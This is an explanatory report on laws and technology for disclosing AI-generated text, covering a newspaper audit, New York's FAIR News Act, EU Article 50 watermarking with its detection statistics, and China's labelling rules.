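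Part of the argument for a legal duty to label AI-generated text is that human authors would not have to label their own work. Publishers who didn't disclose AI-generated text would be breaking the law, and honest publishers would stop losing readers to rivals who are free to say nothing. But most research journals already require authors to disclose AI use, and few seem to comply, so a law's effect would depend heavily on enforcement.

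### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI text, for a total of 9.1%.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper, although independent tests have also found few false positives in news. To check for false positives, the researchers looked at 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, of which Pangram had flagged five. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human-written.

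Pangram flagged AI text in 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it. Because the sample included one article per newspaper, however many each had published, the disclosure rate for all flagged articles may differ. Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of those.

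News readers have a more practical reason than novel readers to want this information. The researchers fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Some of that difference may come from limited editing at small newspapers, which use more AI, but a reader deciding how far to trust an article would still want to know whether AI wrote it.

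At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, AI text was mainly in the opinion pages. Pangram flagged about 4.5% of their opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of their news articles. It found almost none in regular columnists' work. Guests wrote most of the flagged pieces. They included politicians and company executives, whose names are a large part of why people read them.

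### What the New York bill requires

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), or FAIR News Act, is a bill that would require disclosure on any news content that people in the state can read, watch or hear if generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" it. The disclosure would be a conspicuous notice at the top of the page or image, or a spoken one at the start of a recording. The bill's definition of "news media" includes weather, sport and entertainment, and extends to newsletters and podcasts, so a one-person Substack about baseball would probably count.

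The state's attorney general would enforce the duty. A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one. It could also order a publisher to stop the violation, without proof that anyone had been harmed. The attorney general could issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence).

An earlier version, which the New York State Senate printed in July 2025, would also have required a human worker with the power to reject AI-generated content to review it before publication. It would have barred employers from using generative AI to replace news workers or cut their hours, and required consent to train AI on their work. The legislature removed these provisions but kept the label requirement.

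Both houses had passed the final version by 5 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451*. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and as of early December there seems to be no public report of her decision. If she signs, the duty takes effect 60 days later.

Governor Hochul's recent decisions on other AI bills have been mixed. In December 2025 she signed a law that makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Law to Make Advertisers Disclose AI Actors*). On 20 November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI systems warn users that answers may be inaccurate, one of 21 vetoes in that batch of bills (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). She objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy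 warnings*). The news bill is narrower than the vetoed bill because it covers only news media, but unlike that bill, it regulates what publishers print.

### The copyright exemption

The duty exempts only content that is "eligible for copyright registration". American copyright protects only human authorship, so the legislature may have meant the exemption as a simple way to separate human work from machine work. In practice, the exemption could cover most of the articles that readers would want labelled.

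Suppose an editor has an AI system write a 30-sentence report from the minutes of a town council meeting, then rewrites five of the sentences and publishes it. AI "substantially composed" the report, but she might be able to register her contribution for copyright. In 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that a comic book could have limited protection for the way its human author had put it together, but not for its AI-generated pictures. If a court took a similar view of the council report, the editor wouldn't have to label it. Pangram classified 43% of the flagged newspaper articles as mixed, and many of these could be exempt for the same reason.

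The New York State Broadcasters Association opposes the bill but makes the same point in its *NY Legislative Update*, telling members that the practical effect "may be minimal" because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible for copyright.

The exemption also gives publishers another reason to avoid an honest label. If only content ineligible for copyright needs the notice, a newspaper that adds one is more or less announcing that it doesn't own the article and that anybody may copy it. A publisher who might have accepted some loss of trust could be much less willing to give up the copyright too.

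A better exemption would depend on something readers want to know, such as whether a named person checked the report against the minutes. European law comes closer to this by exempting text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. Such an exemption would still not help readers who want to know who chose the words.

### Supporters and the R Street Institute

The bill's sponsors, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, present it as a way to restore trust in the news. Unions provided much of the organised support. In the Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), the Freelancers Union objects to companies replacing its members' labour with AI "away from the public eye".

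Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, gave the strongest reason for a law in an interview for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). He said that newsrooms already publish AI guidelines but "can change them at will", and that nobody can enforce them. The newspaper audit strengthens his case, since most of the newspapers in the sample of 200 had no public guidelines.

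Unions also want to protect jobs, and the bill's opening section lists the "preservation of human news work" among its aims. That doesn't make a label less useful to readers, but a law meant to stop companies from misleading people is easier to defend in court than one meant to make a lawful technology less attractive.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, opposes the bill. In its *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), Spence Purnell argues that editors couldn't follow it. The bill does not define "substantially", so editors would have to guess whether machine transcription, translation or summarising crosses the line. They would then have to answer an unsettled question of copyright law for every article and image. Purnell expects cautious editors either to label everything or to give up AI.

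He is right about the definition, and some of the bill's more sympathetic readers agree. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University and wants more regulation of AI, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms could break the law while acting in good faith. Labelling every article would also be bad for readers. At a newspaper with the average rate of AI text, the notice would be wrong or exaggerated on at least 90% of articles, and readers would soon ignore it.

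The worry about copyright for every article is harder to reconcile with the broadcasters' view that nearly everything is exempt. Both could be true, since an exemption can be broad and still have unclear limits. But an editor who employs reporters and uses AI to transcribe their interviews has little to fear either way, because the reporters' articles are plainly eligible for copyright.

Purnell's remaining objection is that large companies can afford lawyers and small newspapers can't. A local paper with two reporters might use AI to cover council meetings that nobody would otherwise report, and it might stop if it faced a $5,000 penalty. This is a serious drawback, and the audit suggests that it would mostly affect small newspapers, as Purnell expects, because they had more than five times the rate of AI text. Their readers are also the most likely to get a generated article without knowing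 it, so exempting small outlets would leave out much of the problem. The state could instead give them a precise definition, a standard sentence to copy and a warning before the first fine.

How the label describes AI use also affects what readers learn from it. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of showing how journalists and AI had shared the work on an article. The 32 participants found a plain text notice the least effective. A timeline arranged by who did each step made the AI's part seem larger in mostly human articles, while one arranged by task drew attention to the human part of mostly AI articles. The study was small, but its least effective label was the same kind as the New York notice, which has a single approved message.

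### What the penalty would deter

The fines are much smaller than the hundreds of thousands of dollars that the Authors Guild mentions for misuse of its mark, but a news article also earns far less than a book. Suppose a website makes $20 more from a generated article by hiding its origin. A $5,000 fine would make this unprofitable on average if the chance of being fined were above one in 250.

A site that publishes 10,000 of these articles a year gains $200,000, so the fines would deter it only if it expected more than 40 of them. The $20 gain per article is an invented figure, and the bill does not make clear whether each article is a separate offence. To win a case, the attorney general's office would need better evidence than a detector score. It could subpoena drafts, editing records and chatbot logs, which readers and the Authors Guild have no power to demand.

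That power worries the New York State Broadcasters Association, which says it would let the attorney general examine every newsroom. Newsroom records may identify confidential sources, and a politician under investigation by a newspaper might want to see them. The final bill does not specially protect these records, although the original version would have required employers to protect sources from AI tools. A judge could review the records privately and hand over only the parts about AI, which would reduce the danger while keeping the duty enforceable.

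The broadcasters add that a station could be liable for a story it had bought from an agency without knowing that AI wrote it. The newspaper researchers found a similar problem in an article that Pangram labelled human. A quotation in it looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had sent the reporter text from a chatbot. A fair law would punish publishers who knew about the AI use or avoided asking.

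### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Purnell cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The New York notice is much shorter than a candidate's reply, but it would put the state's words at the top of a newspaper's article.

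Advertisers have less protection. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. New York's law on AI performers is therefore easier to defend in court than the news bill, although both require a short statement about AI. Gabe Rottman, of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, warned the Ethics and Journalism Initiative against treating the two as equivalent.

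Rottman also argues that the notice isn't neutral. Newspapers use many tools, and by making them announce only their use of AI, the state would force them to "take a position on this public controversy". The disclosure penalty gives publishers reason to regard the notice as more than information, even when "AI wrote most of this" is a plain fact. Rottman also worries that a court order could stop publication, a much harsher remedy than a fine for a missing label.

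No court has yet reviewed the bill. If one did, New York would probably have to show that it had a strong reason to require the notice and that no milder measure would be enough. The bill's vague definition and its passage about jobs would not help the state's case.

A compulsory notice inside a novel would face at least as much difficulty, because fiction has full First Amendment protection. Requiring a notice on the page where a shop sells the novel looks more like regulating advertising. A law could, for instance, require Amazon to show shoppers the AI declarations it already collects from authors. Courts might still object, but the state wouldn't be dictating what goes in a book. Punishing a false claim that a person wrote the book would be even easier to defend, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

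### Deception without a false sentence

A buyer could be misled about who wrote the shipwreck history even if everything in it were accurate. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (*Virginia Law Review*), Noti-Victor (2025) argues that being misled in this way can harm consumers even when the work makes no false claim about the world. His opening example is Marvel's television series *Secret Invasion*. Most viewers thought nothing of its opening credits in June 2023 until the director revealed that AI had generated the pictures, which caused an outcry. The pictures hadn't changed, and viewers had already known they were fiction.

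Those viewers had what Noti-Victor calls "process preferences", meaning that they cared about how a product was made as well as what it was like. People may object to companies replacing artists, find a machine-made work less authentic, or feel attached to a particular artist whose style an AI system has copied. Sellers know this, which gives them a reason to hide AI use. Copyright gives them another, because they can lose the right to stop others copying a work if they admit that AI made it.

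Noti-Victor accepts that a preference alone doesn't justify a legal duty. Some people would like to know whether a novelist votes or eats meat, and no shop has to tell them. He argues that the preference for human authorship deserves more respect because reading is a social activity, in which people understand themselves and others through what another person made. If readers can't tell which works came from a person, he says, they can treat all of them only as entertainment. This seems too strong, since a reader can still know a poet personally or trust a publisher, but it describes the reader in the bookshop quite well because she knows neither author.

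The obvious objection is that the law lets a footballer put his name on a memoir somebody else wrote without saying so. Noti-Victor replies that a ghostwritten book still connects the reader with a human being, though not the one named on the cover. That is a reasonable answer for a reader who wants human writing, but less so for one who bought the memoir to learn what the footballer thinks. The LessWrong moderators' argument about testimony would also count against ghostwriting.

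Noti-Victor would require disclosure when AI supplies the main creative elements of a work, but not when it merely assists. Under that test, the retired ship's engineer probably would not have to disclose his 400 rewritten sentences, while the novelist who took her plot and characters from a chatbot might have to disclose that. The American Human Authored mark treats them the other way round. Noti-Victor thinks copyright law draws roughly the line he wants, but copyright mainly protects wording, and the novelist wrote all the wording herself.

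### A false label and silence

Existing law already covers some of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, a practice is usually considered deceptive if it involves a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. "Material" means important enough to affect their choices.

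A false "written by a human" on the cover of the shipwreck history easily meets this test, provided someone can prove it is false. The publisher has made a definite statement whose only purpose is to influence buyers. If the cover carries a licensed mark, there may also be a trademark claim.

If the publisher leaves off the label but prints a biography of a nonexistent historian who "spent four years in the archives", that is also a false statement, and it would mislead a buyer in much the same way. The case is weaker when the cover has only an ordinary-looking name, because authors have used pen names for centuries and a name says little about how the book was written.

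If the publisher says nothing about authorship, the FTC would have to show that reasonable buyers assume a person wrote the book and that this assumption affects their choice. Many buyers probably assume this today, but the assumption becomes less reasonable as AI-generated books become more common and better known. A publisher in 2030 could argue that everyone knows half of all travel guides are AI-generated. The legal case against silence would then weaken as readers' need for the information grew, which is a good argument for a specific duty to disclose rather than relying on general deception law.

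Noti-Victor thinks a law requiring disclosure would be more thorough, but he doubts it is politically feasible. He suggests that in the meantime the FTC could pursue individual cases where an omission misleads consumers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), he notes that the agency's work on AI has so far dealt with matters such as competition and personal data, not hidden authorship.

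His other proposal uses a doctrine called copyright misuse. Suppose a publisher claims copyright in a whole novel, hides that AI wrote most of it, and sues somebody for copying it. If the court finds misuse, the publisher can't enforce its rights even in the parts a person wrote. That could make hiding AI use very expensive for a film studio, whose business depends on stopping copies. It would rarely affect someone who publishes fifty cheap romances a year and never sues anyone. A reader who paid for a romance would get nothing from such a case either, because it would help the person who copied the book.

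### When honesty pays a creator

Creators can disclose or risk being caught, whether a state or a website imposes the duty. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice mathematically on a platform such as YouTube, which takes a share of what creators earn.

In the model, a human-made work has a quality of 1, and an AI-generated one has a quality of *v*. If a creator discloses AI use, viewers value the work at a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction varies between creators. It might be nearly 1 for someone who posts weather summaries and much lower for someone who posts love poems. If a creator conceals AI use, the platform detects it with probability *β*. Viewers then reduce the work's value by a further factor *k* for dishonesty, to *fkv*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. If the platform doesn't detect it, the work earns its full value, *v*.

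The creator's production costs and the platform's share are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Disclosure pays at least as well as concealment when

*fv* ≥ *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*.

Solving for *f* gives

*f* ≥ [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βp*] / [*v*(1 − *βk*)].

Creators therefore do better by being honest when viewers don't mind AI very much, or when the chance of getting caught and the penalty are high enough. The table gives the largest discount at which an honest creator does at least as well as a dishonest one. It assumes AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1) and viewers take off another 20% for dishonesty (*k* = 0.8). The penalties are fractions of what a human-made work earns.

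| Chance of getting caught | No penalty | Penalty of one fifth | Penalty of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 46% | 81% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Wu and colleagues assume that the platform catches more than half of concealed AI use, as in the top row. The other rows apply their formula to lower chances of detection, which seem more realistic for books. If disclosure cut earnings by about 6%, as it cut ratings in the creative-writing experiments, writers would earn more on average by disclosing AI use in every case in the top row. In the other rows, they would earn more only with a 10% chance of detection and the heaviest penalty. At a 2% chance, the penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile would be about 2.75 times the work's normal earnings, or $27,500 for a book that earns $10,000.

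Creators in the model can also avoid AI altogether, at a higher cost. When all three choices occur, creators whose audiences most dislike AI make the work themselves, those whose audiences barely mind it use AI and disclose it, and those in between use AI and hide it. Readers who dislike AI, but not enough to stop creators from using it, are therefore the most likely to get concealed AI text.

### What the platform gains and what readers lose

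In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform can make disclosure compulsory or rely on its detector alone. Compulsory disclosure raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI work and the money AI saves creators are both intermediate. If AI work is poor, the requirement mostly discourages people from using AI and attracts too few extra viewers to make up for that. If AI work is excellent, labels put viewers off content that would have made the platform money. If AI saves creators little, the requirement drives them away from using it, which many were barely willing to do.

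As a mid-range example, suppose that the platform keeps 30% of revenue and catches 60% of AI use, and that human-made work costs creators 0.5, as in the paper's charts. Suppose also that AI work is as good as human work and costs half as much. Without compulsory disclosure, about 60% of creators use AI, and 24% of all works are AI-generated and unlabeled. With it, a modest penalty is enough to make everyone who uses AI disclose it, and only 36% of creators still use it. The platform's profit rises by almost 5%, and creators' total profit falls by about 11%.

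The duty leaves creators worse off overall in every case the paper considers. But in the model, someone who makes everything by hand earns the same with or without the duty, so the loss falls on people who use AI or would have used it. The model also leaves out competition between creators. In practice, authors who write their own books might sell more if fewer generated books passed as human work.

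It also leaves out false accusations, by assuming that human creators can always have a wrong label removed at no cost. After what happened to Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, authors have good reason to doubt that assumption. Including these mistakes would make strict enforcement look worse for human creators than it does in the paper.

The most important limit for readers is that the platform chooses the rule that earns it the most. When AI work is good enough, the platform's best policy in the model is to drop the penalty or not require disclosure at all, letting some creators hide their use of AI. The platform still gets its share because viewers keep watching.

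Those viewers count at full value because they don't know what they are watching. In the example without compulsory disclosure, the total value would be about 8% lower if hidden AI works were counted at the value viewers would have given them had they known. With compulsory disclosure, no AI use is hidden, so the total would not change. A legislator who cared about informed readers could therefore reasonably require disclosure where a platform would not, and would have to set the penalty without expecting the platform to want it.

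## Machine-readable marks under European and Chinese law

The rules described so far all depend on an author or publisher who may lose money by telling the truth. European and Chinese law also require the companies that supply AI systems to build a mark into what their systems produce. An author who wants to hide AI use must then remove the mark or find a system without one, rather than just say nothing. A company that marked its text voluntarily might lose customers to rivals that didn't, so it makes sense to require marks from all of them.

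### Two duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties that matter for written work. The European Commission publishes the current wording online as *Article 50*.

Paragraph 2 applies to providers, the companies that supply AI systems. Any text, pictures, sound or video their systems generate must carry a mark that software can read, and there must be a way to detect it.

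Paragraph 4 applies to anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper or a self-published author. They must tell readers that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

Paragraph 2 of Article 50 requires a hidden mark in AI-generated text, including novels and news reports. Paragraph 4 requires a notice that readers can see, but only for a much smaller set of texts. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) list AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts that need no notice. A publisher in Lyon can therefore sell a 90,000-word generated fantasy without mentioning AI, although the AI company has to put the hidden mark in the wording.

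A news article written by AI can also reach readers without a notice. Suppose a Belgian newspaper has an AI system write a report from the minutes of a town council meeting. An editor checks the figures against the minutes and approves the report, and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. The newspaper needs no notice, because paragraph 4 exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

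The guidelines require this review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and neither does a second AI system's approval. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find.

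| Text | Hidden mark from the AI company | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated fantasy novel | Required | Not required |
| Generated council report, facts checked by an editor | Required | Not required |
| Generated council report, only spelling checked | Required | Required |
| Generated, self-published book on climate change that nobody competent reviewed | Required | Required |

The exception makes sense for readers who mainly want accurate news, since a proper check would catch many invented claims like those in the American newspaper audit. But it depends partly on the newspaper's honesty, because a reader who sees no notice can't tell whether an editor checked the report or the newspaper broke the law.

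The shipwreck history is hard to classify. The guidelines define public interest broadly enough to include scientific and cultural developments that people might debate. A book about a ferry that sank last year would probably count, but one about a schooner lost in 1874 might not. If the book contained a photorealistic AI-made image of the sinking, the publisher would probably have to disclose that AI made it, whether or not the text counted.

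Amazon has no duty under Article 50 when it merely sells a book that somebody else generated. The guidelines "strongly" encourage shops and platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the legal duty to give notice falls on the publisher, including American self-publishers who knowingly sell to European readers.

### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until 2 December to add marks to the output of systems already on the market. Publishers got no extra time for their notices, but they don't have to label anything they published before August. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines, which are not binding, on 20 July and left formal adoption until the translations were ready.

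Regulators can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small business, the limit is whichever is lower. A publishing group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while a self-publisher with a turnover of €20,000 would risk at most €600. If that self-publisher gained €500 by leaving the notice off a climate guide, even the maximum fine would deter them only if the chance of getting it were above 83%.

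The duty on AI companies is much easier to enforce. There are fewer of them, and a regulator can test one by generating some text and checking it for the mark, without seeing any author's drafts. The mark also avoids one of the free-speech objections to the New York bill, which was to the bill's requirement for official wording at the top of an article.

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. For pictures and sound, the code requires both a signed record in the file's metadata and a watermark, which is a signal that the AI system places in the content itself and that only software can read. Plain text has nowhere to keep metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. Providers who sign the code must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens, or about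 150 words.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The section on marking AI output had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with Article 50 another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

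The other section, on notices to readers, had 219 signatories, including news sites and advertising agencies but not Amazon or Hachette. A fiction publisher has little reason to sign, since its novels don't need the notice.

A company's signature doesn't show that all of its text already carries a mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was concentrating on pictures and sound rather than text. The extension for existing systems ran out only three days ago, so there is little evidence yet of how well companies are complying.

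### How a text watermark works

An AI system writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the system normally uses a random number to choose between them. To watermark the text, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it.

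Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson. The method below is simpler than the real one, but it is enough to show how the test works.

Suppose the key and the four preceding words determine a coin toss for every possible next word. A word that gets heads is "favoured" at that point in the text. When two words are equally suitable, the system picks the favoured one. If both are favoured or neither is, it picks at random. "Grey" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next, so the system doesn't use it more often overall.

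At least one of two coins comes up heads three times in four, so when the system has a free choice between two words, it ends up with a favoured one 75% of the time. When only one word fits, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the system has to use it, so that word is favoured only 50% of the time. A person writing without the key also uses favoured words 50% of the time.

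To test a passage of *n* words, software with the key counts the favoured words, *k*, and calculates

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

*z* is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance. A higher *z* is therefore stronger evidence of the watermark.

If the system had a free choice for half the words in a 400-word passage, those 200 choices would produce about 150 favoured words and the other 200 words would include about 100, making 250 in total. An unmarked passage would contain about 200 by chance, with a standard deviation of √400/2 = 10, so *z* is (250 − 200)/10 = 5. About one in 3.5 million unmarked passages would score that high.

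The table shows what happens to the score when the passage is shorter or a person has changed it.

| Passage | Favoured words expected | *z* | How often unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words, unchanged | 250 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 400 words, 16 scattered words replaced | 240 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 400 words, half rewritten by a person | 225 | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| 64 words, unchanged | 40 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
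| 400 words by a person, 20 of them freely chosen by AI | 205 | 0.5 | 1 in 3 |

Short passages score lower because they contain fewer choices. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a passage has to be four times as long to score twice as high.

Editing weakens the watermark. A replacement word doesn't reflect the system's choice, and it also disrupts the test for the next four words, because their coin tosses depended on the original word. Sixteen well-spaced replacements therefore spoil the test for 80 words. Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

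With this test, unlike AI detectors that judge from wording alone, plain vocabulary or a formal style can't raise the score, because the coin tosses don't depend on style. That should protect people writing in a second language, as long as they write the words themselves. A human author could still get a high score by quoting a long passage from a chatbot. Anthropic gives no measured error rate for its own test, which may do better or worse than the simplified one.

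### The engineer's book

The retired ship's engineer had an AI system rewrite 400 sentences of 20 words each in an 80,000-word book. If he pasted them back one at a time, the first four words of each would no longer follow the words they followed in the system's output, so the test would work on only 16 words per sentence, or 6,400 in all.

If half of those words were free choices, about 4,000 of the 6,400 would be favoured, along with 36,800 of the other 73,600 words in the book. The total of 40,800 is 800 more than chance would produce. The standard deviation for a book of this length is about 141, so *z* is about 5.7. A test of the whole book would detect the AI system with great confidence, even though the system rewrote only a tenth of the sentences.

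A fully generated book of the same length would have about 50,000 favoured words and a *z* of about 71. A result of "watermark found" alone would not distinguish the two books. Under the code, companies may also report how much of a text their system generated, and a fair check would include that amount.

It is also unclear whether the law requires a mark on the engineer's sentences. The guidelines exempt grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. They also exempt translation, but Claude's translations still carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist writes a book in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, a watermark detector could give much the same result for the English edition as for a generated novel.

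### Claude's watermark and who can check it

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future versions of Claude would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 supported models, including several older ones. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

The watermark applies wherever Anthropic offers Claude, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region, so American readers get the same marks as Europeans even though no American law requires them. The mark stays in the text after copying and pasting. It contains nothing that identifies the user, so it can show that Claude probably worked on a novel but not who used Claude.

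Anthropic also acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may leave no detectable mark, because nearly all the words are still the author's. This matches how many labelling schemes treat spelling corrections, but it is a side effect of the method rather than a decision about what authors should disclose.

Our reader can't run the check herself, because Anthropic offers it only in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and European civil society groups. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also use it. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anybody can already check a picture or other file that Claude made, but that tool reads the file's metadata, so it can't check the text of a novel.

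The code permits the restriction because results for plain text may be misleading or have low confidence. This concern is reasonable because a reader who scans one paragraph could easily take a weak score as proof. But under the restriction, a reader on Substack can scan a post with a detector that estimates its origin from its wording, while only experts can see the more direct evidence. The code says any restriction should end once better methods are established.

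Until then, experts could run the checks for readers. A newspaper with access could test the month's fifty bestselling romances and publish the results, giving the authors a chance to reply. A shop could do even more if companies gave it access. It could test each book on arrival and tell customers what it found before they paid, so they wouldn't have to interpret a *z* score.

A check for one company's watermark does not detect other companies' watermarks, because each company has its own key and perhaps its own method. The law firm Freshfields says the code requires companies to make their watermark checks work together by 2 February 2027. They could do this, for example, by sharing a detection service or by adding a public signal that shows which company's check to use.

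### Why a missing mark proves little

A book without a detectable watermark may still be AI-generated. The AI system may not have had a watermark when it generated the text, or the detector may only work on another company's watermark. The AI-generated passage may also be too short to test, or the author may have rewritten it heavily.

Open models are probably the largest gap. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer. Watermarking usually happens as the model picks each word, and whoever runs the model controls that step and can switch the watermark off or never install one.

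European law only partly covers open-source AI. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to a model that a developer releases as a separate component. The guidelines only encourage developers to make such models easier to mark. Someone who builds a working system from the model may become the system's provider and have to mark its output. If a self-publisher became a provider this way, he would have to watermark his own generated novels, and the rule would again depend on the honesty of the person with the most reason to hide the use of AI.

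A cheat could also generate a book with Claude and have an open model reword every sentence. That might increase the total time from five hours to six, which is still far less than the 320 hours an honest author spends.

Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 books are AI-generated, and that a check finds a watermark in 300 of them and in none of the human-written books. A book without a detected watermark would then have an 86% chance of being human work (600 in 700), up from 60% before the check. If most people hiding AI use switched to systems that don't add watermarks, and the check found only 40 of the 400, the chance would be 62.5% (600 in 960). Readers would then learn almost nothing from the absence of a watermark, although finding one would still be strong evidence that a book was AI-generated.

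The true figure may be closer to the first case for a while. Many people who publish generated text don't try very hard to hide it, and the most convenient systems mostly come from companies that have signed the code. But authors will have more reason to avoid the check as readers and shops come to rely on it.

### China's visible and hidden labels

China already requires AI-generated content to carry labels that readers can see. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the rules and a compulsory technical standard in March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September (Inside Privacy, *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, 2025). *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, describes both a notice that users can see or hear and a label hidden in a file's metadata.

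Under the Chinese rules, AI services must add both kinds of label. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, as Loeb & Loeb explains in *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Platforms must check the metadata and add a warning to content they confirm or suspect is AI-generated, according to the law firm CMS. App stores must check that AI services follow the labelling rules before approving their apps.

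Suppose a woman in Chengdu has a chatbot write a ghost story and posts it on a reading app. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports, in a summary labeled "AI generated, for reference only", that Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan adds a disclaimer to any text a user copies. The rules prohibit tampering with labels, but she could easily delete the disclaimer. Pasting the story as plain text also leaves the metadata behind. If she then doesn't declare that she used AI, the platform can judge the story only by its wording.

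For text, the Chinese system still depends heavily on the person who posts it. A European watermark would be harder for her to remove because it is in the choice of words. But if she obeyed the Chinese rules, her readers would see a label on the story, while European readers would see nothing unless she chose to tell them. The Chinese rules apply to online services, so a printed novel seems to fall outside them.

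The regulator chose this design partly to keep costs down. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an explanation by Yu, the head of the regulator's technology bureau. The system uses visible labels and metadata so that platforms don't all need complex watermarking technology. It doesn't require platforms to run AI detection, and it combines users' declarations with platforms' identification of AI content.

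Warnings about "suspected" AI content could harm human authors. A platform that guesses from the wording whether AI wrote a text will sometimes be wrong, and its label appears in public, unlike the result of a Substack scan. If regulators punish platforms for missing labels more often than for wrong ones, platforms will have a reason to label doubtful cases.

The evidence on compliance comes mostly from officials and companies. Caixin Global reports that several companies and platforms, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the social media platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, introduced labels or detection tools when the rules took effect. Yu says that the major platforms complied quickly and that labelling has expanded rapidly, but Yu works for the agency responsible for the rules.

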